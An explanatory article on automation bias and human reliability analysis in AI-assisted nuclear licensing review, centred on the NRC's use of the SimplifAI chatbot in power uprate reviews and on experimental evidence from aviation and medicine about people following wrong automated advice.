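# Human Error and Reliability in AI-Assisted Safety Regulation

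## Regulatory review, automation bias and human error probability

A safety regulator is a public body that decides whether a company may build and run a hazardous facility, such as a nuclear power station, and then checks that the company keeps to the terms. Both jobs consist largely of looking for faults in other people's documents and construction. Regulators have begun to use AI tools for parts of this work, including summarising applications, comparing them with requirements and sorting inspection findings, while people still make the decisions. Researchers who study human error in AI-assisted regulation examine how people's own search for faults changes when they have these tools. They draw on two older bodies of work. The first is psychological research on automation bias, the tendency to use automated output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. The second is human reliability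 analysis (HRA), a family of engineering methods for identifying human errors and estimating their probability.

### Licensing, inspection and the missed deficiency

In licensing, the applicant carries the burden of proof. A company that wants to run a reactor submits a safety case, a large set of documents intended to show that the plant is safe, and the regulator's staff judge whether it succeeds. *Human Reliability Analysis* (2022), a guide by Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) for its own inspectors, sets out both roles. The site licence requires the operator to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety, and to review it periodically. Inspectors assess that case and use their own judgement to decide how closely to examine it.

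A nuclear licensing decision usually goes through several layers of review. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) lists the typical layers as preliminary analysis, technical review by staff, management oversight, independent verification when an issue is novel, and sometimes public comment or a vote by the commissioners of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). One technical review can take months, and a whole proceeding can take years.

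Inspectors start from the plant, comparing its equipment, records and daily staff practice with the licence and safety case. These can differ widely, so ONR wants the analysis of an existing facility to describe tasks as people actually do them, rather than as someone might imagine them from drawings and procedures.

A deficiency is a real safety-relevant fault in an application, a facility or its records that the review should find. A miss occurs when a reviewer, an AI tool or the whole process fails to identify a deficiency. A false finding is a reported deficiency that does not exist. An applicant has every reason to contest a false finding, which can bring the error to light, but a miss produces no finding to contest.

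Operating the plant may not reveal the error either, because much safety equipment stands idle until something else goes wrong. ONR uses the term latent errors for mistakes in maintenance, testing or calibration that have no immediate effect and show only when an event requires the safety system to act. The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979 included one. According to *WASH-1400* (Bartel, 2016), a history written for the NRC, the regular pumps in a cooling circuit failed, and the backup pumps did not work because of an unauthorised maintenance procedure. The operators did not notice because an indication on the control panel was ambiguous.

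A fault in the paperwork can lie dormant in the same way, and for longer. Suppose an application claims that the emergency diesel generators have fuel for seven days, but the calculation uses an electrical load that another chapter contradicts, and the fuel would actually last five. The plant could run for thirty years without losing outside power long enough to reveal the error.

### Errors around an automated aid

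The concept of automation bias comes from aviation. By the 1990s investigators attributed many aviation accidents to human error, and the industry and US federal agencies had responded by automating flight systems, using computers to calculate fuel-efficient routes, navigate and detect faults. In *Automation*, a report to NASA on several years of experiments with Kathleen Mosier and others, Skitka describes the resulting worry that aids meant to reduce human error might create new kinds of it. *Automation Bias*, a 1998 paper by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, still called the phenomenon "recently documented". They applied the term to the errors people make when they use an automated cue as a mental shortcut in place of their own careful search and thought, and they studied pilots in flight scenarios where two kinds of these errors could occur.

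An omission error is a failure to act on a problem because the automated aid did not flag it. In the fuel example, the AI check flags nothing in the diesel chapter, and the reviewer moves on without comparing the two load figures. A commission error is following wrong automated advice despite available contrary evidence. In the same example, this happens if the tool reports that the fuel supply meets the requirement and the reviewer signs despite the contradicting table in the same file. Commission errors can also produce false findings, as when a tool reports that a document is missing and the reviewer writes to the applicant about it, although the document is in the appendix.

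Skitka counts it as a commission error when people act on automated advice without checking it, or when they check it but discount what other sources show. A rule requiring reviewers to open the source document could help with the first kind of error but would do little about the second.

In a cockpit, an aid that fails to give a warning is easy to distinguish from one that gives a wrong instruction. The distinction is less clear in document review, where a tool that marks an unmet requirement as met has both failed to flag a problem and given bad advice.

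By definition, a reviewer makes an omission error when they miss a problem because the automation failed to flag it. But people also miss things without automation, so a reviewer who overlooks a deficiency that the AI also overlooked may have missed it anyway. To address this, Skitka's group compared volunteers with and without a monitoring aid on the same events. Those with the aid did better overall but missed more of the events that the aid failed to announce. Both results matter to a regulator, and an average over all the events would have shown only the improvement.

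Complacency, the decline in monitoring after an automated system has proved reliable, develops more slowly. An inspector might open every maintenance record behind the tool's summaries in the first month, find the summaries accurate, and open almost none of the records a year later. Stein points out that an aid with 95 percent accuracy may do the most damage at this stage, after its users have learned that checking is usually a waste of time.

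Under-reliance, the opposite of over-reliance, means rejecting or neglecting correct automated advice. For example, the tool may catch the mismatch in the fuel calculation, but the reviewer dismisses the finding because the tool has produced a series of false ones that week. A regulator that worried only about excessive trust could push its staff into this error and miss deficiencies that the software had already found.

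Stein, who works on nuclear policy at the Breakthrough Institute, treats automation bias as a problem of people and organisations more than of AI models, and sums it up in the question "When the AI makes an error, will anyone catch it?" The evidence comes mostly from pilots, clinicians and missile crews. Stein grants that there is little direct evidence from nuclear regulators, because their large-scale use of AI is still limited, and presents the argument as an early warning.

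### Why nuclear power put numbers on accidents and on people

Engineers had a quantitative language for such questions long before AI arrived, and they had developed much of it because serious reactor accidents are too rare to count. For the first decades of nuclear power, regulators managed without probabilities. In the late 1940s an American advisory committee led by the physicist Edward Teller proposed to keep people away from reactors by a formula:

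exclusion distance in miles = 0.01 × √(reactor power in kilowatts)

A 250-megawatt reactor therefore needed five miles of empty land. The rule soon proved unworkable even at Hanford, the remote site in Washington state where the government made plutonium. Regulators came to rely on design-basis accidents, a list of mishaps judged credible on engineering grounds, such as a major pipe rupture, that a plant's safety features had to withstand.

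This left open the public's obvious question of how likely a severe reactor accident was. A 1957 government study estimated that one could kill 3,400 people, but offered only expert opinion on its likelihood. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes unsuccessful attempts in the 1960s to do better. One estimate was at most one major accident per 500 reactor-years, which would still have allowed up to two a year in a fleet of a thousand reactors. Another gave probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶ per reactor-year. The regulatory staff concluded that the estimates were useless.

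The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, known by its document number, WASH-1400, was the first full probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led it with a staff of more than fifty. A PRA models accident sequences and estimates their frequencies from the probabilities of component and human failures, to determine what can go wrong, how likely it is and what the consequences would be. One volume of the study, NRC's *Accident Definition and Use of Event Trees* (1975), explains in its opening lines that plants had not run long enough for anyone to estimate the risk of rare accidents from operating records, as an insurer would. The analysts instead had to model accidents as combinations of smaller failures for which they did have data.

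Their main tool was the event tree, which they adapted from the decision trees of business analysis. The NRC glossary entry *Event tree* describes it as a diagram that starts from an initiating event and branches according to whether each plant system succeeds or fails, until every path ends in safe recovery or damage to the reactor core. After a pipe break, for example, one branch point is whether the reactor shuts down and another is whether the emergency cooling starts. Each branch has a probability that depends on what has already happened along the path, and multiplying the frequency of the initiating event by these probabilities gives the frequency of that sequence. Suppose a certain pipe break occurs once in 1,000 reactor-years and leads to core damage if the operators fail to switch the cooling pumps to a second water source, which happens once in 100 such breaks. That sequence then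 has a frequency of one in 100,000 reactor-years.

The figure of 1 in 100 is a human error probability (HEP), the probability that a person fails at a defined task under stated conditions. Boring (2012), in *Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis*, puts typical values for skilled actions between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, within a range from 1 in 100,000 to certain failure. The main purpose of HRA is to supply these probabilities to a PRA, though an analysis can also stop at identifying where errors are likely and why.

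Human reliability analysis is older than probabilistic risk assessment. NRC training slides trace it to the 1950s, when Sandia National Laboratory studied human error in aircraft weapons systems. In 1962 Alan Swain of Sandia presented the first formal method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), and he spent the decade collecting error data, mainly on nuclear weapons assembly. THERP entered reactor safety through WASH-1400 and took its final form in 1983 in Sandia's *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*. Its dozens of successors mostly keep the same outline. The analyst breaks a task into steps, starts from a basic error probability and adjusts it up or down for performance factors such as workload, training or interface quality. The method treats an error as the product of circumstances and does not assign blame.

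A review group under the physicist Hal Lewis praised WASH-1400's methods in 1978 but found that the study had understated its uncertainties and handled human error poorly. In January 1979, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. The Three Mile Island accident happened two months later. It was a small loss of coolant, a type of accident that WASH-1400 had identified as more important than people had thought. The operators relied on a panel indication that a relief valve was closed when it was open, and they ignored alarms about the temperature in the containment building. The accident helped restore the study's credibility. Work on human reliability expanded, and in 1995 the NRC formally endorsed the use of PRA.

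Another concept from this tradition is dependence, the degree to which one failure makes a second more likely. Two backup pumps offer little protection if the same technician has maintained both incorrectly. The same is true of two reviewers who have read the same misleading AI summary. ONR already asks inspectors to look for a version of this problem in power plants, where operators may rely so heavily on automatic protection that they no longer perform their own safety actions reliably.

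Applying these methods to the regulator's own staff is a newer step. Nuclear HRA was developed around control rooms and maintenance crews. ONR's principles also cover engineers, analysts and managers who never touch the plant, but these are people whose work the regulator examines, not its own staff. Stein observes that the existing guidance covers the applicant's use of automation but not the regulator's. In *Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence*, Skogstad, Boring and Hayes (2024) describe a technical obstacle as well: the standard values in HRA methods predate AI systems, and reliance on such systems may grow so gradually that a static estimate goes out of date.

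### Four probabilities of a miss

Four probabilities describe how likely a given deficiency, such as the faulty fuel calculation, is to be missed. The AI tool misses it with probability a, and a reviewer working without the tool misses it with probability h. Because the tool's output changes the task, a reviewer who has the tool has two miss probabilities, h0 if the tool did not flag the deficiency and h1 if it did. The three reviewer values are HEPs for the task of finding that deficiency.

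The earlier terms correspond fairly directly to these quantities. If h0 is higher than h, the tool's failure to flag a fault has made the reviewer less likely to find it, which is characteristic of omission errors. Misses that follow a wrong "requirement met" also count toward h0, because the tool has left the deficiency unflagged. Complacency would appear as a rise in h0 over months of use. Under-reliance raises h1, which would be zero if reviewers acted on every correct flag. False findings need a separate count because all four quantities concern misses.

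An analyst judging an AI-assisted review has to answer two separate questions. The first is how often anyone notices when the AI is wrong. For a single reviewer and a deficiency the AI missed, that depends on h0 alone. The second is whether the assisted process misses fewer deficiencies than the unaided one, which requires comparing h with an average of h0 and h1, weighted by how often the tool fails to flag a deficiency. The two answers can differ. A tool that rarely misses anything could lower the total number of misses even if its users had almost stopped looking for deficiencies themselves. The remaining misses would then be largely of the kinds the tool fails to detect, and the same kinds could be missed in every application it is used to review.

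None of the reviewer values can be estimated directly from a regulator's files, because the files don't record deficiencies that everyone missed. Estimating these values requires already knowing where the deficiencies are, either because later events exposed them or because a tester inserted them on purpose. A deficiency inserted to test whether reviewers find it is called a planted defect.

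## Mapping the review and defining what can go wrong

An error probability is meaningful only for a particular task. Before estimating a, h, h0 or h1, an analyst has to find out what the tasks are, who does them and what information those people have. Human reliability analysts call this task analysis. In an AI-assisted review, the analyst also has to find every point where the tool's output reaches a person, and which person sees it first.

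Outsiders can follow the NRC's reviews of power uprates fairly closely because the agency has published its procedure and some of the prompts its staff give to the AI.

### A power uprate from application to decision

A nuclear plant's licence caps the power its reactor may produce. A power uprate raises the cap, and the owner needs the NRC's approval because many of the plant's safety analyses assume the old figure. Pham (2024), in *Preliminary Recommendations on Improving the Power Uprate Application and Review Process*, distinguishes three types. The smallest uprates, of up to 2 percent, come from measuring reactor power more precisely. "Stretch" uprates go up to 7 percent, and extended uprates, which usually need major new equipment such as turbines or pumps, go up to 20 percent. The NRC has approved more than 170 uprates and expects many more, because a 2022 law gave utilities tax credits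 that help pay for them.

The owner usually meets NRC staff before applying. After the owner applies, a project manager coordinates an acceptance review, which checks whether the application is complete enough to examine. A graded screening then sets how closely the staff will look at each technical area. Specialists carry out the detailed review, send the owner requests for additional information, and draft a safety evaluation with gaps where they are waiting for answers. When the answers arrive, they complete the evaluation, which records why the NRC finds the change acceptable. According to Nakanishi's September 2025 presentation, *Use of Artificial Intelligence for Power Uprate Reviews*, the review covers about 120 technical areas and 17 technical branches, and the goal is to finish in under 12 months.

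The AI tool in this process is SimplifAI, a chatbot for NRC staff. It launched in August 2025, runs on an OpenAI model and answers from NRC documents instead of the web, according to FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026). For uprates, the agency has set up two "companions", one for project managers and one for technical reviewers. Each is a version of the chatbot with its own instructions, curated documents and ready-made prompts. The table follows Nakanishi's description of their uses.

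| Step | What the AI produces | Who sees it first |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance review | A check for required elements; material for the acceptance memo | Project manager |
| Kick-off meeting | A one-page summary of the plant and the proposed changes | Project manager, who briefs the reviewers |
| Graded screening | A table assigning each section of the application to a level of review | Project manager |
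| Detailed review | Comparisons with earlier applications; extracts from the plant's licensing documents | Technical reviewer |
| Information requests | A check of the application against questions the NRC asked in past reviews | Technical reviewer |
| Safety evaluation | Templates for the technical evaluation | Technical reviewer |

In September 2025, the companion for technical reviewers was less mature than the one for project managers. Staff were still testing its prompts with reactor and containment reviewers on live applications.

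The right-hand column matters because a project manager cannot be a specialist in 120 areas, so any mistake in the first three rows goes first to someone who may not know enough to spot it. For the smallest uprates, the project manager may also be the only person to read the application closely. Under NRC's *Power Uprate Process* (2019), a technical branch can decline to write its part of the evaluation for these uprates and just concur with the result. The project manager then checks that the application covers the right topics and that the existing analyses still hold.

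A map drawn from slides and procedures is a first draft, because staff may work differently in practice. An analyst would want to watch a few reviews and note, for instance, whether the project manager reads the application before or after the AI's table.

### From the map to failure events

A failure event has to be defined specifically enough for two observers to agree on whether it happened. The definition should include the person, the task, the AI output they were shown and the deadline for acting. The final safety evaluation is a sensible deadline because until then a reviewer can still send a question and recover from an earlier oversight.

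Suppose an uprate will send hotter water through pipes in a room that houses an emergency pump. The applicant reports the hotter water in one chapter, but writes in another that the uprate does not affect the room's ventilation. The room could become too hot for the pump's motor. The review could miss this deficiency in four ways:

- The AI is silent and the reviewer misses the deficiency. The comparison with earlier applications turns up nothing about the pump room, and the reviewer does not notice the contradiction either.
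- The AI is wrong and the reviewer follows it. The tool extracts an outdated temperature limit for the room, and the reviewer accepts the new temperature as being within it, although the current limit is on file.
- The AI is right and the reviewer overrides it. The tool points out that the two chapters disagree, and the reviewer dismisses this as a quirk of wording.
- The AI screens the area into light review and nobody looks again. The tool reads that the ventilation is unaffected and recommends minimal effort, and no specialist opens the chapter.

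The first two events contribute to h0, but they are worth separating because they need different remedies. Better independent search would help with the first, while the second calls for checking the tool's extracts against the original documents. The third event contributes to h1.

The first event also needs splitting by type of deficiency. Comparing an application with precedents and old questions should work best on faults that reviewers have seen before. But Pham's working group expected new issues to arise when owners combine uprates with other changes, such as more highly enriched fuel, which they plan to do. A tool could do very well on familiar faults and help little with new ones, so a single value of a for the whole review would hide the difference.

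### When an area drops out of the review

The probabilities h, h0 and h1 don't cover the fourth event, because they apply only when somebody has the task of examining the area, and after a screening error nobody has that task.

The NRC's screening uses three bins. As Pham describes them, Bin 1 is for areas that the uprate should not affect, such as flood protection and compressed air. These areas need little or no review, and the safety evaluation may cover them all in one table with a short statement that nothing has changed. Bin 2 is for areas that the uprate affects, but with little consequence for nuclear safety. If the existing analysis still covers the new conditions, the staff confirm this and stop. Bin 3 areas, including the spent fuel pool and the service water system, get a detailed review.

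SimplifAI is prompted to put each numbered section of an application in a bin, explain the choice and name the criterion. The criteria leave room for judgement. Pham lists ventilation systems without a safety function under Bin 2, but Cusumano, in *Graded Approach to Power Uprate Reviews*, uses them as the example for Bin 1. Cusumano also gives the same examples for Bins 2 and 3, presumably because the right bin depends on the plant. The guidance was still a draft when NRC staff presented it at the *Public Meeting to Discuss Power Uprate Draft Graded Approach Guidance* in December 2025.

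The pump room shows why this step needs care. The applicant's mistaken statement that the ventilation is unaffected is the kind of evidence that puts an area in Bin 1, so the mistake itself helps to keep reviewers away. The figure that contradicts it is in another chapter, and a tool that judges the application section by section may never connect the two.

Wrongly putting an area in Bin 1 also removes the whole area from review. If an area contains five deficiencies and a reviewer misses one in five, the review still finds about four, but it probably finds none if the area is wrongly in Bin 1. An analyst who recorded these as five separate misses would be treating them as independent, even though they have one cause.

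The event has a chain of its own. Suppose that 50 of the 120 areas need more than a light look. The tool wrongly puts 1 in 20 of these in Bin 1, the project manager accepts 9 in 10 of the wrong placements, and the specialists leave 4 in 5 of those as they are. The probability for each area is then:

0.05 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.036

Across 50 areas, that comes to 1.8 per application that nobody examines properly. The inputs are invented, but they show which data an analyst would need from the NRC. The last factor depends heavily on whether specialists must confirm each Bin 1 placement, a step Nakanishi does not describe. Pham's group did plan guidance to help reviewers adjust the bins as more information came in.

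Later reviewers could also catch the error. The 2019 procedure sends the draft evaluation of most uprates above 7 percent to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent panel of experts. But NRC staff now expect that the committee will not need to review most uprates, according to *Process Improvements for Power Uprate Reviews*, a summary of December 2025 meetings by NEI, the industry's trade association.

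People can put areas in the wrong bin even when they sort without AI. Pham proposed the bins almost a year before SimplifAI existed, and NRC staff were doing the first sorting themselves. An analyst therefore has to compare AI-assisted screening with screening by staff alone. An analyst who instead compared AI-assisted screening with a full review of all 120 areas would blame the AI for misses that come from the decision to review less.

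The NRC has measured this kind of error in another task. Homiack's *Advancing NRC Event Analysis* describes a classifier that picks out plant operators' event reports that involve human performance. The researchers built it from 14,533 records covering 1993 to 2017. When its results are scaled to an average year of 137 reports, the classifier would pass 114 to a human reader, 43 of them relevant. It would set aside the other 23 unread, including 2 relevant reports. It would therefore miss 2 of the 45 relevant reports, or about 4 percent, which Homiack considers acceptably low.

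The researchers designed the classifier to miss few reports, so it saves only 17 percent of the sorting work. A similarly cautious uprate screen would send many unaffected areas to detailed review and lose much of the time it was meant to save. A miss may also do more harm there. Losing 2 event reports in a year leaves a small gap in the data, but an area wrongly left out of detailed review may contain a fault in a plant about to run at higher power.

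### What regulators and laboratories were doing in 2026

In November 2026 NRC's *How We Are Using SI* listed four uses of AI. (An executive order that September led the agency to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI.) SimplifAI and Microsoft's Copilot were in use, while a government-wide AI service and tests of commercial chatbots from OpenAI and Google were at an earlier stage. The list understates the agency's use of AI. Basia Sall, the NRC's chief data officer, told FedScoop in March that the agency had combined many uses into these entries and that most were still pilots. *NRC's AI Journey* (Flanders and Sall, 2025) described plans to extend AI to acceptance reviews and inspections in 2026 and to pilot AI agents.

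The main use of AI for inspectors so far is preparing for inspections. *FY26 Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* (Flanders) lists this use alongside uprates and licence renewals, and NRC researchers have studied whether machine learning can help decide what to inspect. A tool that directs inspectors to some equipment draws their attention away from the rest, so the analyst should look for the screening error here too.

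The NRC was rewriting its AI strategy in the autumn of 2026. *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the agency's chief AI officer, Caroline Carusone, wanted to judge success by whether inspectors spend less time on administration and reviewers find information faster. She added that this must not compromise the quality or independence of the agency's decisions. The existing plan has seven groups of performance indicators, including productivity, adoption and public confidence. None covers missed deficiencies, so a tool could do well on all seven while h0 rose.

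France's nuclear safety authority, ASNR, and the German expert organisation GRS are working with the NRC on a framework for using language-processing software in nuclear oversight, with case studies from each country. Outside the nuclear field, the Impact Assessment Agency of Canada is introducing ChatGPT Enterprise and Copilot, according to Arts Incubator's *Canada integrates AI into federal impact assessments to cut costs*. Its staff would use AI to transcribe meetings, automate routine documents and analyse large volumes of public comments. A summary of those comments can also produce a miss if it omits the only submission that identified a real hazard.

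Applicants are adopting AI too. *AI approach to interpret TS* (2026), a report from Idaho National Laboratory, starts from the hypothesis that language models can speed up the preparation of licence amendments, including those for uprates. If similar models write an application and help to review it, they may miss the same errors.

The Department of Energy has gone further and tested a tool that writes licensing documents. In March 2026 the department announced that Everstar's Gordian had turned safety documents for a generic gas-cooled reactor into part of an NRC licence application (Department of Energy, 2026). Gordian generated the 208-page document in one day, while the department says a team would normally need four to six weeks. An expert then checked the document for accuracy, consistency and missing information, and the department praised its quality and rigour.

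*The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (Nuclear News, 2026) gives a more mixed picture. A DOE spokesperson told the magazine that the expert considered the output about right for a "Revision 0", or first draft. The tool also had trouble distinguishing a parameter's safety limits from its operating ranges.

That confusion is serious and easy to overlook. Suppose a reactor's coolant normally runs at up to 750 degrees and must never exceed 800. If a document gives 800 as the top of the normal range, it allows routine operation up to the safety limit. Gordian cites its sources, which helps against invented numbers, but here the cited source would contain the number, and a reviewer would have to notice that it was mislabeled. Newer tools may not make this mistake, but it is a good example of the second failure event, in which the AI is wrong and the reviewer follows it.

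### Measured results and projected savings

The Everstar trial measured the time taken for only one document. That time, one day, covers generating the draft and excludes the time experts would need to check and correct it. The four to six weeks are the department's estimate of typical practice, since no team wrote the same chapter for comparison. The department's claim that AI could cut both document preparation and regulatory review by as much as 50 percent is a projection from a study by its National Reactor Innovation Center.

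Argonne National Laboratory's figures are also mostly projections. *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews* (Dave, 2026) begins with an analysis of more than 1,200 documents from advanced reactor applications, which found no blocking issue in 95 percent of the exchanges between the NRC and applicants. Dave proposes that AI agents act as intermediaries and settle such exchanges, and expects this to shorten reviews by 65 percent and save up to 77 percent of the labour. The same slides compare a 15-month, $28 million review with an earlier application by NuScale, a reactor developer, which took seven years and cost $500 million. This comparison implies cuts of 82 percent in time and 94 percent in cost, so the two sets of figures must rest on different baselines.

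The remaining 5 percent of exchanges matter most for safety. An agent that settles routine questions must first recognise which ones are routine, and if it mistakes a serious issue for a routine one, the issue may never reach a specialist. This is another case of the screening error, and the projected savings don't measure how often it would happen.

The NRC also credits AI with shortening reviews, according to a statement by Sall reported in June 2026 in *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says* (Graham, 2026). AI probably helps, but other changes have also shortened reviews. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Advancing Regulatory Efficiency* (2025) credits parallel reviews, better management and the handling of the advisory committee with cutting up to eight months from construction permit schedules. The bins also save time on uprates. To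 isolate the AI's share, the NRC would have to compare similar applications reviewed under the same procedure, with and without the tool.

Even a sound measurement of time saved would not answer the safety question. Homiack's classifier results come closest because they include a count of what the software missed. This gives something like a value for *a*, but only for one narrow task. Neither the classifier results nor the time savings provide a value for *h0* or *h1*.

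### Who checks, and under what conditions

Agencies and developers respond to concerns about AI errors by saying that people check the AI's work. Nakanishi describes SimplifAI as support for professional judgement and insists on a "human in the loop". The Energy Department's formula is "experts design, AI accelerates, and experts validate".

The AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), by Guerra and Khlaaf, opposes using language models to write licensing documents and warns that small errors can pass into safety cases. It also points to a possible conflict of interest, because AI companies are investing in the nuclear firms that are meant to power their data centres.

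The Everstar trial offers evidence for both sides. The department knows about the confusion between limits and ranges, which shows that checking can work. But the trial was a demonstration focused on the quality of the output, and a reviewer with a dozen other sections to finish reads under different conditions. "Experts validate" describes who is responsible for checking, but the two sides disagree about how often those experts succeed, which is a question about h0.

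New deadlines and fee caps at the NRC make that question more pressing. A May 2025 executive order required the agency to set fixed deadlines of no more than 12 or 18 months for its licensing decisions. The NRC has also capped its review fees from October 2026, in line with those schedules (NRC, *Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties*, 2026). A reviewer who wants to reopen a Bin 1 area in the tenth month would be up against both the deadline and the budget. The NRC is also rewriting its rules, and its chairman told Murphy (2026), in *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*, that this work would continue well into 2027.

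The second condition is staffing. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Nuclear Power* that the NRC had a net loss of about 500 staff between July 2024 and June 2026, mostly through voluntary retirement. The NRC's own status report shows that it hired 72 people and lost 357 in the first nine months of the 2026 fiscal year. At a Senate hearing covered in FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism* (2026), Commissioner Bradley Crowell said that the most experienced people had left and "they'll be replaced by interns and fellows".

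The NRC presents SimplifAI partly as a way to capture institutional knowledge before experienced staff leave. It may work well for looking up how the agency handled a similar case in 2008. Catching a mislabelled safety limit is harder, because the reviewer has to know enough to distrust a plausible answer. Newer staff have less of that knowledge, and long reliance on the tool could keep them from acquiring it.

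In human reliability analysis, time pressure and inexperience are performance factors, and they would raise h as well as h0. Comparing an AI-assisted review from 2026 with an unaided one from 2015 would therefore mix the effects of the tool with those of shorter deadlines, the bins and the loss of senior staff. The unaided reviewers used as the baseline need the same deadline, the same bins and about the same experience as the AI-assisted reviewers.

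## What experiments show about following automated advice

Most of the usable error rates come from experiments in aviation and medicine, because a simulated flight or a written patient case takes minutes and the experimenters know the right answer, having set it themselves. A regulator could need a year to review one application twice, with and without an AI tool, using comparable staff and the same deadline. However, participants in the aviation and medical experiments had far less material to consider than a licensing reviewer has.

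### Simulated cockpits

Skitka's group compared volunteers with and without a monitoring aid by having eighty undergraduates fly eight short trials on a desktop simulator. The students kept a target centred with a joystick and pressed buttons when the aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half also had an automated monitor that announced these events and recommended a response. Across 100 events, the monitor was right 88 times, failed to announce an event six times and was wrong six times. The experimenters told this group that the monitor could fail but that the map and gauges were always accurate.

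Students with the monitor missed an average of 2.44 of the six silent events, or 41 percent (h0 = 0.41), while students without it missed 0.18, or 3 percent (h = 0.03). Anyone could have confirmed these events with a glance at the screen. The monitor also gave six wrong instructions. Students followed an average of 3.92 of them, or 65 percent, and nearly a quarter of the students followed all six.

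The ratio between 0.41 and 0.03 doesn't apply to licensing. A contradiction between two chapters is hard to find even without a tool, so h starts much higher and cannot rise by as large a factor.

In a follow-up by Skitka's group, 144 students worked with the fallible monitor, some alone and some in pairs. The pairs did not do significantly better than people working alone. On average, the crews missed 1.85 of the six events the monitor failed to flag and followed 3.25 of its six wrong instructions. The co-pilots also had multiplication problems to finish, so, like most second reviewers, they could not give the task their full attention.

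*Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (Aviation Today, 2000) describes an experiment in which Mosier and colleagues tested professional airline pilots on simulated flights. When the alerting system announced an engine fire that did not exist, virtually all of the pilots shut the engine down, even though the experimenters had reminded them that five other indicators would show a real fire. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs, leaving the engine running would be safer. They knew the right procedure and did not follow it, which is a reason to distrust surveys that ask reviewers whether they check the AI's output.

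### Wrong heart readings and biased X-ray models

For decades, electrocardiographs have given doctors automated advice by printing a suggested diagnosis along with the heart trace. In 2003, Tsai and colleagues tested the effect of wrong suggestions. Readers interpreted 57 percent of the findings correctly without the wrong suggestions and 48 percent with them.

Southern and Arnsten (2009), in *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*, studied the next step, the treatment decision. At teaching conferences, they gave 105 hospital residents a short case and an ECG trace. A wrong computer reading raised the share who recommended revascularisation, a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, from 10 to 30 percent, but did not change how the residents read the trace. An agency that checked only the accuracy of its reviewers' technical notes could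 miss a similar effect on the final decision.

The largest of these early trials used image-reading AI. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease explained a patient's breathing failure. They were 73.0 percent accurate on two cases without AI. They then saw three cases with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. One biased model rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over.

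The standard model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points and the biased ones lowered it by 11.3.

The trial also tested a remedy by showing half the participants heatmaps of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model's prediction. This followed guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, which had asked developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians could review it. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows a heatmap whose bright areas lie on the bones, outside the lungs, because the model was estimating age, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia.

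With heatmaps, the standard model raised accuracy by 4.4 points and the biased models lowered it by 9.1 points. Accuracy under biased advice was 2.3 points higher with heatmaps than without them, but this difference was not statistically significant (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The heatmaps may have helped somewhat, but they fell far short of restoring the lost accuracy.

SimplifAI gives a written criterion for each screening choice, which is easier to read than a heatmap, so a project manager might do better than these clinicians. But the trial gives reason not to count the explanation as a safeguard before anyone has tested it.

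### Doctors using language models

Language models answer in fluent prose, can cite documents and usually wait for the user to ask. The first randomised trials tested whether access to them helped. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises an early trial by Goh and colleagues, in which GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, though the model did well on its own.

*GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh and colleagues, 2025) then examined decisions about tests and treatment. The trial randomised 92 physicians to use either GPT-4 plus their usual resources or their usual resources alone. According to NEJM Journal Watch, 67 were attending physicians and 25 were residents, and each worked through five complex cases based on real patients. The GPT-4 group scored significantly higher but took longer. Nobody planted errors in either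 trial, so the results measure the overall benefit of access and do not provide a value for h0.

Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians saw recommendations without errors, while for the other half the researchers had deliberately inserted errors in three of the six cases.

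The group with error-free advice scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3 percent for the group with flawed advice. Physicians' first-choice diagnoses were right in 90.5 percent of cases in the first group and 76.1 percent in the second. The 76.1 percent figure covers three cases with altered advice and three with good advice. If the second group did as well as the first on the cases with good advice, its accuracy on the altered cases would have been about 62 percent.

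Even this result may understate how strongly wrong answers influence the physicians who read them. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the averages include physicians who never saw the errors.

Everyone in the trial worked with AI, so it shows how much worse people do with wrong advice than with right advice, but not whether they did worse than they would have done alone. Estimating the difference between h0 and h requires a third group working without AI. Qazi and colleagues have since run a trial with 72 physicians and ChatGPT-5.1 (*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*). It again put errors in three of six cases but tested a way of prompting more scrutiny.

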